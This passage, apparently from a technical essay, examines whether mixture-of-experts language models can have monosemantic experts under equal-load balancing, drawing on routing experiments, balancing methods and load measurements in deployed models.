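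Regrouping does not always have this effect. When Corral and colleagues merged the forms of each word in the novel *Clarissa*, its vocabulary shrank from 20,492 items to 9,041, but the fitted tail exponent stayed the same. Equal shares require a grouping that is coarse where items are rare and fine where they are common.

There may well be meaningful groupings like that. Suppose punctuation makes up 12.5% of tokens. Under equal load it must occupy at least eight of 64 experts, which counts as splitting if "punctuation" is one concept. But the eight experts might each handle a narrower category, such as commas in lists, commas after opening clauses, full stops or apostrophes. A person could name each of these categories, so the same routing could count as eight monosemantic experts. For rare concepts, a router could group bird species under "birds", birds with other animals, and animals with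 plants, until the group was common enough to fill an expert.

Sixty-four coherent groups of equal frequency would have an entropy of 6 bits, the same as 64 equally loaded experts. The right-hand side of the identity would then be zero, and the router could avoid both bundling and splitting. The 5.5 bits in the Zipf example measure the uncertainty about 100,000 fine-grained concepts, so an expert's concepts may still have something in common.

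The counting argument therefore implies *unrelated* bundles only if the tail contains no coherent groups with the right total frequency, which is about 1.56% of tokens for 64 experts with one active per token. If such groups cover only part of the tail, only the remaining concepts must be bundled with unrelated ones. The absence of such groups is an empirical premise that Zipf's law doesn't support. Testing it requires a standard of coherence that doesn't depend on the routing, because otherwise a researcher could invent a category for any expert's tokens after seeing them. One reasonable standard is that a short description of the expert must predict which new tokens it will receive.

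Even if coherent groups exist, training may not find them. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why it might favour unrelated bundles. First, concepts that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons without interfering with each other, so it may be efficient to put C++ code and cookery in the same expert. Second, load balancing over small batches can spread each subject across the experts. If a batch contains mostly medical text and the loss penalises unequal load within that batch, the router has to send medical text to all the experts. After many such batches on different subjects, every expert has processed some of each.

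The batch argument depends on how developers apply the balancing loss. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches contain about 4 million tokens, so each batch can include a wide mix of subjects. The argument is stronger for models like the Arcee Trinity family, whose developers add a balancing loss computed within each sequence.

Lasy and colleagues studied which concepts each expert groups together by taking the 20 SAE latents that best predicted the router's choice of that expert. A language model described each latent, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A fully coherent expert would have all 20 latents in one cluster, while 20 randomly selected latents would span about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's latents spanned 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to instructions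 for the C and C++ preprocessor and to spices and herbs.

These experts are far from covering one narrow subject. They are more coherent than chance, but it is hard to say by how much. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and a random selection would occupy fewer if the sizes were unequal. On the other hand, the method assigned each latent to at most one expert, which may have made the sets look more varied than they are. The comparison also can't separate the effect of equal load from that of interference, which would favour bundles of unrelated concepts even in a model without a balancing loss.

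If a researcher gives up the fixed list, the arithmetic still holds for any list fixed in advance, but it does not imply that experts must be uninterpretable.

### Could a combination of experts stand for a concept?

Requiring one *expert* per concept is a choice of definition, and a router that picks several experts per token could instead assign each concept a set of experts. There are E!/(k!(E − k)!) ways to choose k experts out of E, or 4.4 billion for 64 experts and k = 8. Dai and colleagues used this figure to argue for small experts. A layer with 16 experts and two active allows only 120 combinations. Splitting each of those experts into four and activating four times as many raises the number of combinations to 4.4 billion without changing the total expert parameters or the amount of computation.

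Such a code is harder to interpret than a single unit. Each of the 64 experts belongs to one eighth of all possible sets of eight. If 100,000 concepts each had their own set, spread evenly, an average expert would belong to 12,500 of those sets. Knowing that one expert ran would narrow the possible concepts only by a factor of eight, and a researcher would need to know all eight experts to identify the concept. The researcher would also have to label 100,000 sets instead of 64 experts.

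The sets are also unlikely to be stable. When the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have nearly the same router score, a small change in context can swap them, so the same concept activates a different set. Every set has 8 × 56 = 448 neighbours that differ from it by one expert, and a researcher would have to decide which of these differences matter. Interventions also become harder, because switching off one expert would disturb the thousands of concepts whose combinations include it, instead of removing a single concept as it would if the expert were monosemantic.

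A model could also encode a concept as a sequence of experts across layers. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert at each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens that took the same path often had related meanings. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words of similar meaning.

Their numerical test used clusters as a stand-in for these paths. At each layer, they sorted the part of each token's vector that affects routing into 32 clusters, then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. Samples of ten tokens from these groups contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the part that doesn't affect routing. An automated check rated at least 95% of groups of either kind as interpretable. So the part that affects routing does seem to group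 different words that have a similar function.

This is good evidence against bundling along a path, but not against splitting. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than there are tokens in the sample. The tokens on one path can form a coherent group because the group is narrow, even if the same concept's other tokens take thousands of other paths.

Without the one-expert rule, the limits on single experts still apply to a researcher who labels experts individually, but they no longer restrict what the researcher can learn about a concept from the routing as a whole.

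### What if a token carries several concepts?

The argument assumes that each token carries one concept, a simplification that is false of real text. A comma can be inside a quotation, in French and part of a list at once. Lestrade counted 17 levels of broader categories above "submarine" in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so a single noun can carry a chain of concepts.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a toy model without this assumption. Each feature i is present in an input independently, with probability pᵢ. The sum of the pᵢ is the average number of features per input, and it need not be 1. Even when it is 1, many inputs contain no features or more than one. For example, with three features at probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, only 47% of inputs contain exactly one.

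The limit on splitting still holds when tokens carry several concepts. The tokens of concept i that reach expert j are a subset of that expert's tokens, so pᵢAᵢⱼ ≤ 1/E under top-1 routing, and concept i needs at least E·pᵢ experts. Bundling is different because the same token now counts for several concepts. Adding up pᵢAᵢⱼ over all concepts therefore gives the expert's load multiplied by the average number of concepts on its tokens.

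This leaves more room for accurate labels. Suppose there are two experts, and 50% of tokens carry only concept A, 20% carry only B, and 30% carry both, so A's frequency is 80% and B's is 50%. The router can send the tokens with only A to expert 1 and all the others to expert 2, which gives each expert exactly half the tokens. The label "A without B" would then describe expert 1 exactly, and "B" would describe expert 2 exactly. Concept A is still split between the experts, as the inequality requires, but neither expert is a mixture of unrelated tokens.

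Whether expert 2 is monosemantic now depends on the definition. All its tokens carry B, but three fifths of them also carry A, and the routing alone doesn't show whether the expert uses A. Overlap helps less with rare concepts. A concept that occurs on 0.01% of tokens can't be present in every token sent to an expert that receives 1.56% of all tokens, however many other concepts those tokens carry.

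The conflict between equal load and heavy-tailed concept frequencies does not depend on assuming one concept per token. It remains if every token carries exactly k concepts and goes to the k matching experts. The share of tokens reaching each expert is then the frequency of its concept, so equal load requires every concept to have a frequency of k/E. In OLMoE, all 64 concepts would need a frequency of 12.5%.

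Treating each combination of concepts as a single concept would restore the original setup, including the entropy identity. But the list of concepts would be much longer, and most of its entries, such as "comma, in French, inside a quotation", would be rare and of little interest.

### Does the whole expert have to be monosemantic?

A polysemantic expert can still contain monosemantic neurons, because no balancing loss acts on neurons individually. Suppose an expert receives 1.56% of all tokens, and one of its neurons is active on 0.01% of all tokens, all of them closing brackets in LaTeX. That neuron would be active on about 0.64% of the expert's tokens and silent on the rest.

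Lasy and colleagues similarly distinguish an expert's weights from the router's decision to use that expert. If concepts that share an expert rarely occur together, as in their interference argument, the sharing may not harm the model's computation and may only make the log harder to read.

There is evidence of organisation below the level of the expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored neurons in six models by their contribution to the layer's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine or code, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of the selected neurons and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random selections.

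Some of this overlap arises because the router sends similar text to the same experts. To allow for that, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so an expert that serves several subjects tends to use different neurons for each. But medicine is much broader than the concepts in the counting argument, and a neuron that matters for medical text may still respond to many different things in it.

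Using probes, Herbst and colleagues also found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than those of dense models, and they argue that the expert as a whole is interpretable too. They reason that if an expert's neurons are mostly single-concept and are activated only by a coherent family of inputs, the expert should perform a coherent task. But this assumes that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. Single-concept neurons are not evidence that it does, since an expert could have one such neuron for preprocessor instructions and another for spices.

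Choosing the neuron as the unit therefore removes the conflict with equal load, but it loses much of the advantage of using experts, because researchers again have to label thousands of small units and can no longer use the router's log to see which ones were active.

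## What happens when each word is tied to one expert?

In 2021 a group at Facebook AI Research trained language models without a learned router. A lookup table assigned each vocabulary entry (a word or piece of a word) to one expert, whatever the context. These models come closest to testing the counting argument on real text. If each entry is a concept, then the list of concepts is fixed, every token carries exactly one, and anyone can count the frequencies. The table also prevents an entry's occurrences from being split among experts, so any entry that accounts for more than one expert's equal share of tokens must overload its expert.

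### Building a balanced table

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, let the table choose the expert but still gave that expert the token's full vector. An expert could therefore treat "bank" differently in different sentences, although the choice of expert ignored the sentence. Their simplest table assigned words to experts at random. This produced uneven loads, so they also built a balanced table before training began:

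1. Count how often each word occurs in the training data.
2. Go through the words from most to least frequent.
3. Give each word to the expert with the smallest total so far.

The loads became much more even, but not equal, because some words were more common than an expert's whole share.

Suppose the 100,000 concepts in the Zipf example are words and there are 64 experts, so an equal share is 1.56% of the tokens. The five most common words each exceed that share. Step 3 never adds another word to an expert that holds one of them, because some other expert is always emptier. The sixth most common word also ends up alone, but only narrowly. The other 58 experts split the remaining 99,994 words, with about 1,700 words and 1.37% of the tokens each.

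When each word is tied to one expert, six experts are monosemantic at the level of words, and the busiest expert carries 5.3 times the average load. This table is a compromise between exactly equal load, which splits common words across experts, and the earlier router without a load target, which overloaded one expert far more.

More experts make the imbalance worse. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, called poor balance "to some extent inevitable" for such tables as the number of experts grows, because the same frequent words must fit into smaller buckets. They simulated several tables with word frequencies from their own data. The greedy table above improved the balance with 64 experts, but not significantly with 8 or 512. A likely reason is that with 8 experts the buckets are large enough for almost any table to balance well,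 while with 512 the most common words overfill their buckets under any table.

In the Zipf example, no word exceeds one expert's equal share of the load with 8 experts, but five words do with 64 and 42 do with 512. With 512 experts, the busiest would have 42 times the average load. Clark and colleagues capped each expert at twice the average load. Under that limit, about 95% of the occurrences of the most common word would get no expert.

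### Does it matter which words share an expert?

Roller and colleagues tested this in a 751-million-parameter model trained to write Reddit comments. They put 64 experts in one of its 11 decoder layers. The vocabulary had 8,008 entries, so each expert served about 125 entries on average.

They grouped similar words by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the word vectors of a trained dense model, and gave each expert one cluster. For the opposite test, they spread the words in each of these clusters evenly over all the experts. The table shows the validation perplexities, where lower is better, along with those of a dense model and of learned Switch Transformer routers.

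| How the layer chose an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Balanced table | 23.16 |
| Table with similar words dispersed | 23.17 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Table with similar words together | 23.90 |
| Learned router with balancing loss | 23.65 |
| Learned router without balancing loss | 24.80 |
| No choice (dense model) | 24.90 |

Grouping unrelated words did no visible harm. Grouping related words made the result 0.74 points worse than with the balanced table, erasing more than two fifths of the experts' gain over the dense model.

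Roller and colleagues hypothesize that experts are most useful for making fine distinctions, which are those between similar words. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have similar vectors, so an expert that serves both must use the same weights to tell them apart. If they have separate experts, the table has already separated them. An expert that serves "Tuesday", "fry" and the semicolon has an easier job because its inputs have dissimilar vectors.

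If this is right, the experts will be hard to interpret. The counting argument doesn't determine which rare concepts share an expert. A researcher would like one expert to handle the days of the week, but the training objective might reward grouping unrelated concepts instead. Lasy and colleagues' interference argument also suggests this.

The experiment doesn't establish this, though, because grouping similar words probably changed the loads too. K-means ignores word frequency, so a cluster containing "the", "a" and "of" could take a large share of all tokens. Roller and colleagues don't report the loads of their clusters. The random table also had uneven loads and lost only 0.06 points, so the clusters' loads would have to be much more uneven to explain the whole difference, which is possible.

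Noise is a smaller worry. Clark and colleagues treated differences in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) below 0.02 as insignificant in their own models. Grouping raised the loss by about 0.03, and the losses for the other three tables were within 0.003 of each other.

The random table also helps explain why balancing matters. A learned router without a balancing loss was barely better than no experts, but the random table did well despite having uneven loads and no balancing loss. So moderately unequal load doesn't seem to hurt prediction much in itself. The learned router more likely did badly because it collapsed, which a fixed table can't do.

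Not every fixed table worked. One that used the previous word instead of the current one scored 24.16, and one that used only the position in the text scored 25.07, worse than the dense model. Vocabulary size also mattered. On a set of Wikipedia articles, with 16 experts, the table based on the current word slightly beat a learned router when the vocabulary had 8,008 entries (11.58 against 11.67) and lost when it had 267,739 (32.32 against 31.76). With the larger vocabulary, each expert served nearly 17,000 words on average, most of them presumably rare. Perhaps sharing an expert with related words helps rare words more than common ones, but the experiment didn't test grouping with that vocabulary.

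These models were small by current standards, and words are not concepts in the sense used in most of the counting argument. A table that assigns each word to an expert can't give "inside a quotation" its own expert or separate the commas in a list from other commas. A fixed table also can't show what assignments a router would learn.

### Learned assignment with exact balance

The router in *BASE Layers* can send a token to any expert, as long as all experts receive exactly the same number of tokens in training. Its scores depend on the token's vector, not only on the word, so different occurrences of a common word can go to different experts. In the main runs, each processor handled 2,048 tokens at a time and had to send exactly 16 to each of 128 experts. If "the" made up 6.9% of those tokens, as it did in the 1961 word counts, it would occur about 141 times and need at least nine experts.

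Balancing such small batches could also scatter each subject across all the experts, as in Lasy and colleagues' argument about batches. BASE therefore shuffled tokens randomly across processors before assigning them to experts.

After training, each token goes to its highest-scoring expert. Balancing a whole text would let later tokens affect the routing of earlier ones, which would leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict. Without this balancing, the expert loads were reasonably even, though less so than in models trained with a balancing loss.

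*BASE Layers* lists the five most frequent words for 21 of the 128 experts, and many of the lists are easy to label. One expert's words were "is", "was", "be", "been" and "were". Another's were "his", "'s", "its", "their" and "our". Others had numbers, single letters or verbs of saying. The choice of expert often depended on the current word alone, which the paper calls a fairly superficial signal. For many of the unlisted experts, the choice depended on longer context and was harder to display.

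These lists are a selection, and they don't give the share of each word's occurrences that an expert received, so they can't show whether a word was split among experts. "The", "of" and "and", the three most common words in the 1961 counts, appear in none of them. The assignment may have spread these words thinly over many experts, or they may just as well dominate experts that the paper left out. A test on more recent learned routers suggests that context helps to spread common words. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) fed these routers random tokens with Zipf-like frequencies, and the loads were more uneven than on real text, whose frequencies are also Zipf-like.

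The experts in BASE resemble the clusters that did badly in the Reddit experiment. Roller and colleagues noticed this and suggested it could be a disadvantage of learned routers. A router scores experts with a simple function of the token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors tend to get the same expert whether or not that helps prediction. Readable groups may therefore form more because of how routers compute scores than because the groups help the model.

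Overall comparisons of the two methods don't settle this. In models with 4.5 billion parameters, Roller and colleagues found that the fixed table predicted better than BASE throughout training. Clark and colleagues found the reverse in a much larger comparison, which covered six model sizes and 2 to 512 experts. A modified version of BASE did best, a method based on reinforcement learning came next, and a fixed table came last. However, their table was cruder than Roller's. It chose each word's expert by dividing the word's ID number by the number of experts and taking the remainder.

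### A later test with the opposite result

Nobody seems to have repeated the grouping experiment with loads held equal. The nearest later test is in *StableMoE*, by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), who wanted to stop tokens from changing experts during training. They found that 15.4% of tokens in a BASE model still changed experts after 80% of the training steps.

Their remedy had two stages. For the first tenth of training, the model learned its routing with a balancing loss, while a simpler router learned to predict that routing from the word alone. They then froze the simpler router and used it for the rest of training. It is in effect a table that assigns each word to an expert, and it groups related words. One expert's most frequent words were adjectives, while other experts' were pronouns, conjunctions, numerals or nouns about politics.

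| Routing method, 32 experts | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| StableMoE's learned table | 19.28 |
| BASE, frozen into a table early in training | 19.41 |
| Fixed hash table | 19.63 |
| BASE | 20.04 |
| No experts (dense model) | 23.02 |

Here the tables from learned routing beat the hash table. StableMoE also beat it in a larger model with 64 experts, by 16.22 to 16.37. The balancing loss discouraged very uneven groups, so the result fits the suspicion that uneven loads caused some of the harm in the Reddit experiment.

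But the two layers differed in more than how they grouped words. StableMoE multiplies an expert's output by a learned weight, which the hash layer does not, and that alone might account for the difference in loss. The gap at 32 experts is also only 0.018, just under the threshold that Clark and colleagues used. The evidence that grouping unrelated words helps prediction is therefore weaker than it appeared from the 2021 results, nor is there good evidence that grouping related words helps. In both experiments, a layer could predict well with experts full of unrelated words, so good prediction is no evidence that a layer's experts are readable.

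### Word tables in a current model

Both *DeepSeek-V4* models still use a fixed table in their first three MoE layers, which replace the dense layers at the start of the previous generation. The documentation of NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* describes a table with one row per vocabulary entry and one column for each of the six active experts, so every word has six fixed experts. According to the documentation of FlashInfer, a library for running such models, router scores still set the weights of those six, so context can change how much each expert contributes but not which experts run.

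The larger model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries and 384 experts in each of these layers. Each word is tied to six experts, so an average expert handles about 2,000 words. With equal load, each expert would process 1.56% of tokens, but a word that made up 5% of the text would give each of its six experts at least 3.2 times that load. Adjusting a bias could not move any of that word's occurrences to other experts.

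*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) mentions this design alongside several reports that the earliest MoE layers are the hardest to balance. That difficulty may be why DeepSeek chose the design. A table stops loads from drifting as the model trains, although it does not make them equal. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the hash only as a predefined function of the token's ID, so it is unclear whether related words share experts.

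## How equal are expert loads in practice?

The counting argument assumes exactly equal loads, but most training methods only push loads towards equality. The standard balancing loss penalizes unequal loads, but they will remain unequal if this improves prediction by more than the penalty. Another common method adjusts loads back towards equality after every batch. Hard quotas make loads exactly equal, but few language models use them. The choice of tokens to balance over also matters, because loads can be equal across a whole corpus but very unequal on one kind of text.

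### The price of matching experts to concepts

Suppose a layer has eight experts, with one active per token, and the text contains eight concepts with Zipf frequencies, from 36.8% for the most common down to 4.6% for the rarest. If the router gives each concept its own expert, the loads equal the concept frequencies. If the router is also certain of every choice, then Pᵢ = fᵢ, and the balancing loss α · E · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ becomes α · E · Σᵢ fᵢ². In this case

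E · Σᵢ fᵢ² = 8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/64) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8)² ≈ 1.65

compared with 1 for equal loads. With α = 0.01, the one-to-one match adds about 0.0065 to the training loss. Prediction loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the match pays for itself if it lowers perplexity by more than about 0.65%.

Gradient descent adjusts the router's probabilities token by token rather than comparing whole arrangements like this. The penalty for sending a token to expert i is the slope α · E · fᵢ, which is α times that expert's load relative to the average. The busiest expert has 2.9 times the average load, so the penalty for sending a token there is 0.029, compared with 0.004 for the least busy expert. The loss therefore favours moving a token of the most common concept from the busiest expert to the least busy one only if the move raises the token's prediction loss by less than about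 0.026, which corresponds to a 2.5% drop in the probability of the correct next token. An expert that has already specialised in the concept could easily have a larger advantage. Early in training, when the experts are nearly alike, no such advantage offsets the penalty, so an expert may never come to specialise in the concept.

The price rises quickly with the number of experts:

| Arrangement | E · Σᵢ fᵢ² | Extra loss at α = 0.01 |
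|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts, one for each of 8 experts | 1.65 | 0.0065 |
| 64 concepts, one for each of 64 experts | 4.63 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 concepts, 63 with their own expert and the rest in a 64th | 24.4 | 0.23 |

The last row is the router without a load target from the earlier Zipf example. Its balancing penalty is about three times the total reduction in loss (0.07) that Roller and colleagues' Reddit model got from using experts, so training would be unlikely to produce such a router. The penalties in the table are also for a single layer, and developers often sum the balancing loss over all the MoE layers.

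An uncertain router would have a lower balancing loss. If it gave the right expert only slightly more probability than the others, every Pᵢ would be close to 1/E and the loss would be close to α, whatever the loads. But such a match would be fragile, since slightly lowering the busy expert's probability would send its tokens to other experts.

### Steering loads with a bias

A balancing loss also interferes with learning to predict text, because its gradient changes the router for reasons unrelated to prediction. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid this with a bias for each expert:

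1. The router adds each expert's bias to its score and picks the k experts with the highest totals.
2. The layer weights the outputs of those experts by their original scores, without the bias.
3. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every expert that received more than the average number of tokens by 0.001, and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer by the same amount.

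Loss-free balancing is stricter than the usual balancing loss. The loss adds a fixed penalty for a given imbalance, which a large enough benefit from uneven routing can outweigh. Loss-free balancing keeps lowering an expert's bias for as long as the expert is overloaded, so the bias eventually outweighs any score the router gives that expert.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on text held out from the training corpus, so the mix of subjects was the same as in training. Their balancing loss had a weight of 0.001.

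| Model | Balancing method | Busiest expert's load ÷ average load | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters | Loss | 1.72 | 9.56 |
| 1B parameters | Bias | 1.04 | 9.50 |
| 3B parameters | Loss | 1.52 | 7.97 |
| 3B parameters | Bias | 1.04 | 7.92 |

The load figures are averages over layers. In the Zipf example with 64 experts, the most common concept needs six experts if all loads are exactly equal. It would still need six if each expert could carry up to 1.04 times the average load, but only four if the limit were 1.72 times. Equal load over the training mix is therefore a close approximation for models trained with the bias rule.

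A balancing loss with a large enough weight can balance expert loads as well as the bias rule does. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 1B-parameter models with many settings and kept the one with the best validation loss for each method. The selected weight for the balancing loss was 1, a hundred times the value in the Switch Transformer. With that weight, the experts' average deviation from the target load was 0.074, compared with 0.089 for the bias rule, but the prediction loss was higher (3.690 against 3.654).

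Han and Zhong also show that the biases act as Lagrange multipliers for the equal-load constraint in an assignment problem. If the router's scores stay fixed and the bias steps are small enough, every expert's load ends up within E − 1 tokens of the target. In their experiments, the target was 24,576 tokens per expert and E − 1 was 63, so the guarantee would limit the deviation to 0.3%. But each token has a gap between its scores for any two experts, and the step must be less than half the smallest difference between two tokens' gaps for the same pair of experts. With 262,144 tokens per batch and scores between 0 and 1, the step would have to be below 0.000004, while the step used in practice is 0.001. Real scores also change throughout training. The proof explains why the rule moves loads towards equality, but the measurements are better evidence of how close they get.

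DeepSeek has used the rule in its largest models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes good balance throughout training. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the same step of 0.001, along with a balancing loss inside each sequence. This loss discourages little except extreme imbalance, because its weight is only 0.0001. An expert with ten times its equal share of a sequence would add about 0.001 to the training loss for each token it receives.

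### Hard quotas

In expert-choice routing, as described in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the router scores all N tokens against all E experts, and each expert takes the c tokens that score highest for it. Because every expert takes the same number of tokens, the loads are exactly equal without a balancing loss or bias term. Setting c = kN/E keeps the total computation the same as when each token picks k experts.

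The counting argument changes because the number of experts per token is no longer fixed. Suppose a concept makes up 8% of tokens and each of 64 experts takes 1.56%. One expert could fill its quota with this concept while no other expert picked the concept's remaining tokens. The concept would not be split, but most of its tokens would pass through the layer without any expert computation. Bundling is still unavoidable, because an expert that specializes in a concept with a frequency of 0.01% has to fill the rest of its quota with other tokens.

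Most language models can't easily use expert choice. Later tokens compete with earlier ones for the same places, so the routing would leak information about the text to come. BASE would have the same problem if it balanced a whole text in use. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model with nine MoE layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token could leak more than 50 bits per token. Identifying one entry in their vocabulary of about 32,000 takes only 15 bits. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) rejects expert choice because of this leak, and because some tokens get less computation than others or none. Diffusion language models avoid the leak because they process all positions of a text together.

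### Which tokens does the target cover?

Whether expert loads are equal depends on the set of tokens over which they are measured. A developer can balance loads within each sequence, within the few sequences that one device processes at a time (a micro-batch), within the global batch that all devices process in one training step, or over the whole data distribution.

The counting argument depends on a concept's frequency within the set of tokens over which load is balanced. Closing brackets in LaTeX might make up 0.01% of a corpus but 3% of a mathematics paper. With one of 64 experts active per token and equal load in every sequence of 4,096 tokens, each expert takes 64 tokens per sequence. A sequence from the paper would contain about 123 closing brackets, so they would need at least two experts, although the concept is far too rare to need splitting in the corpus as a whole. Balancing by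 sequence also spreads each subject over all the experts, as in Lasy and colleagues' argument about batches. If a tenth of the corpus is code, balancing over the whole corpus would instead let six of the 64 experts handle only code.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computed the balancing loss within each micro-batch, which often contains only a few sequences, usually from one subject. They instead added up the expert counts from all devices before computing fᵢ. If there were too few devices to process the global batch at once, they kept a running count over its successive parts.

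| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Fall in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B | 120B | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 0.016 |
| 3.4B | 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 0.020 |
| 15B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 0.031 |
| 43B | 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 0.014 |

These gains are two to five times the 0.0065 penalty for a one-to-one match in the example with eight experts. So routing can improve prediction enough to outweigh such a penalty, although here the change affected every layer and nobody checked whether experts matched concepts.

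The improvement came from the variety of the text in the global batch. The number of tokens used to compute the loads hardly mattered, even though a larger set gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's load. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the loads from a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. With the smaller model and 120 billion training tokens, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch. Reducing the weight of the load-balancing loss while still using micro-batches helped much less. Cutting the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 only reduced perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it further to 0.001 gave 8.159.

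The bias rule's perplexity also depends on how many sequences the loads are counted over. It was 8.521 with 4 sequences, worse than with the balancing loss, and 8.080 with 512 sequences.

The timing of global balancing also mattered. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching to it after 10,000 steps gave a final perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 when it was used from the start and 7.383 without it. Much of the routing seems to settle early, when experts have few advantages to offset the penalty for unequal load.

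Under global balancing, the experts also became more specialised by subject. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15, but with global balancing many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. However, each training step of the largest model took 5.8% longer, mostly because loads on individual devices were less even. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss to the global one reduced the slowdown to 2.6%. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) studies scope and specialisation in smaller models.

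Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ϕ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, try to balance load over the whole data distribution. Their method keeps a running average mᵢ of the router's probability for each expert, and the loss sets each expert's penalty weight from mᵢ instead of the current batch's fᵢ. In the version that worked best, the weight is log mᵢ + 1, which falls steeply for neglected experts. The busiest expert then had 1.10 times the average load, compared with 1.61 times with mᵢ itself as the weight, and validation loss fell from 3.098 to 3.084. These load figures come from average router probabilities, which may not match the number of tokens sent to each expert.

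The running average also made batch size less important. Going from 32 to 512 sequences per batch raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.30 percentage points with ϕ-balancing, 0.78 with the standard loss and 0.88 with the bias rule. In practice, though, ϕ-balancing balances load over a few batches rather than the whole data distribution. The best results came from giving the current batch 60–70% of the weight in the average, so the last four batches together had at least 97%.

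Widening the balancing scope removes the conflict caused by a batch's narrow mix of subjects, but not the conflict caused by unequal concept frequencies in the corpus. Chen and colleagues prove that the only minimum of their objective is where all experts have the same average probability. With 64 equally loaded experts, a concept on 8.27% of all tokens needs at least six of them, however large the batch is. A wider scope also can't resolve the conflict with the uneven clusters that Yang expects from routing by meaning alone, if those clusters are uneven across the whole corpus.

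Developers can also relax the equal-load target by balancing mainly between devices, as Dai and colleagues do. With eight experts on a device, one could receive several times the average load if the other seven received less. Unlike a larger batch, this eases the conflict between equal load and uneven concept frequencies in the corpus.

### Loads in deployed models

Trained models can have very unequal loads in use. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ISER-MoE*, recorded the routing in all 61 MoE layers of *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* as it read prompts. On average, the four busiest of a layer's 384 experts took 13.02% of the assignments, compared with 1.04% with equal loads. Each of the four therefore had, on average, about 12.5 times the mean load and, with six experts active per token, processed almost 20% of all tokens.

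The first three layers use fixed tables, which no bias can balance, but they can't account for this imbalance. Each token goes to six different experts, so four experts can take at most two thirds of a layer's assignments. Even if four experts took that share in all three table layers, the four busiest experts in each of the other 58 layers would still take more than 10% of assignments on average.

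The workload is a likelier explanation. The trace combined 4,340 requests and 18.2 million prompt tokens from five sources: school mathematics, exam questions on many subjects, instruction following, scientific programming and agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task over many steps. Agentic coding made up 91% of the trace, whereas pre-training used a broad mix of web pages, books, code and papers. Later training stages may also have changed the routing. So the trace doesn't show that DeepSeek's bias rule failed to equalise loads over the pre-training text, and DeepSeek hasn't published the per-expert loads needed to check whether it did.

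The skew was mostly stable for this workload. The four busiest experts took 13.6% of assignments within single batches, hardly more than over the whole trace, which is consistent with the same few experts being busy throughout. Spreading experts over processors evens out much of the difference in load. With 48 experts on each of eight processors, the busiest processor had 1.40 to 1.45 times the average load on four of the five sources and 1.69 times on school mathematics. On random tokens it had 2.00 times the average, consistent with balance holding best on text like the training mix. Peng and colleagues reduce the remaining imbalance by copying busy experts to other processors.

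Skew on a single task can be just as large. *TopoEP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured loads in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 MoE layers, 128 experts per layer and eight active per token. Averaged over layers, the busiest expert in a layer had 7.34 times the mean load on mathematics problems and 7.08 times on code. In the most uneven layer, the ratios were 12.93 on mathematics and 8.85 on code. The highest possible ratio is 16, when an expert receives every token, so a ratio of 7.34 means it receives 46% of tokens and 12.93 means 81%. From one micro-batch to the next, only 16% of the eight busiest experts changed on mathematics and 20% on code.

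Such figures do not show whether load was equal over the training mix. Under equal load, each of these experts would process 6.25% of all tokens. An expert that receives 46% of the tokens in mathematics problems can still process 6.25% overall if such problems make up less than about 14% of the mix and the expert receives few enough of the other tokens.

In *From Score Distributions to Balance*, Shahout, Cai and colleagues (2025) cite DeepSeek-MoE-16b-chat's uneven loads on school mathematics as evidence that balancing in training doesn't ensure balance in use. They say the model's developers used the bias rule, whereas Dai and colleagues describe balancing losses for that architecture. With either method, a bias or router learned on one mix of text has no mechanism for equalising loads on another.

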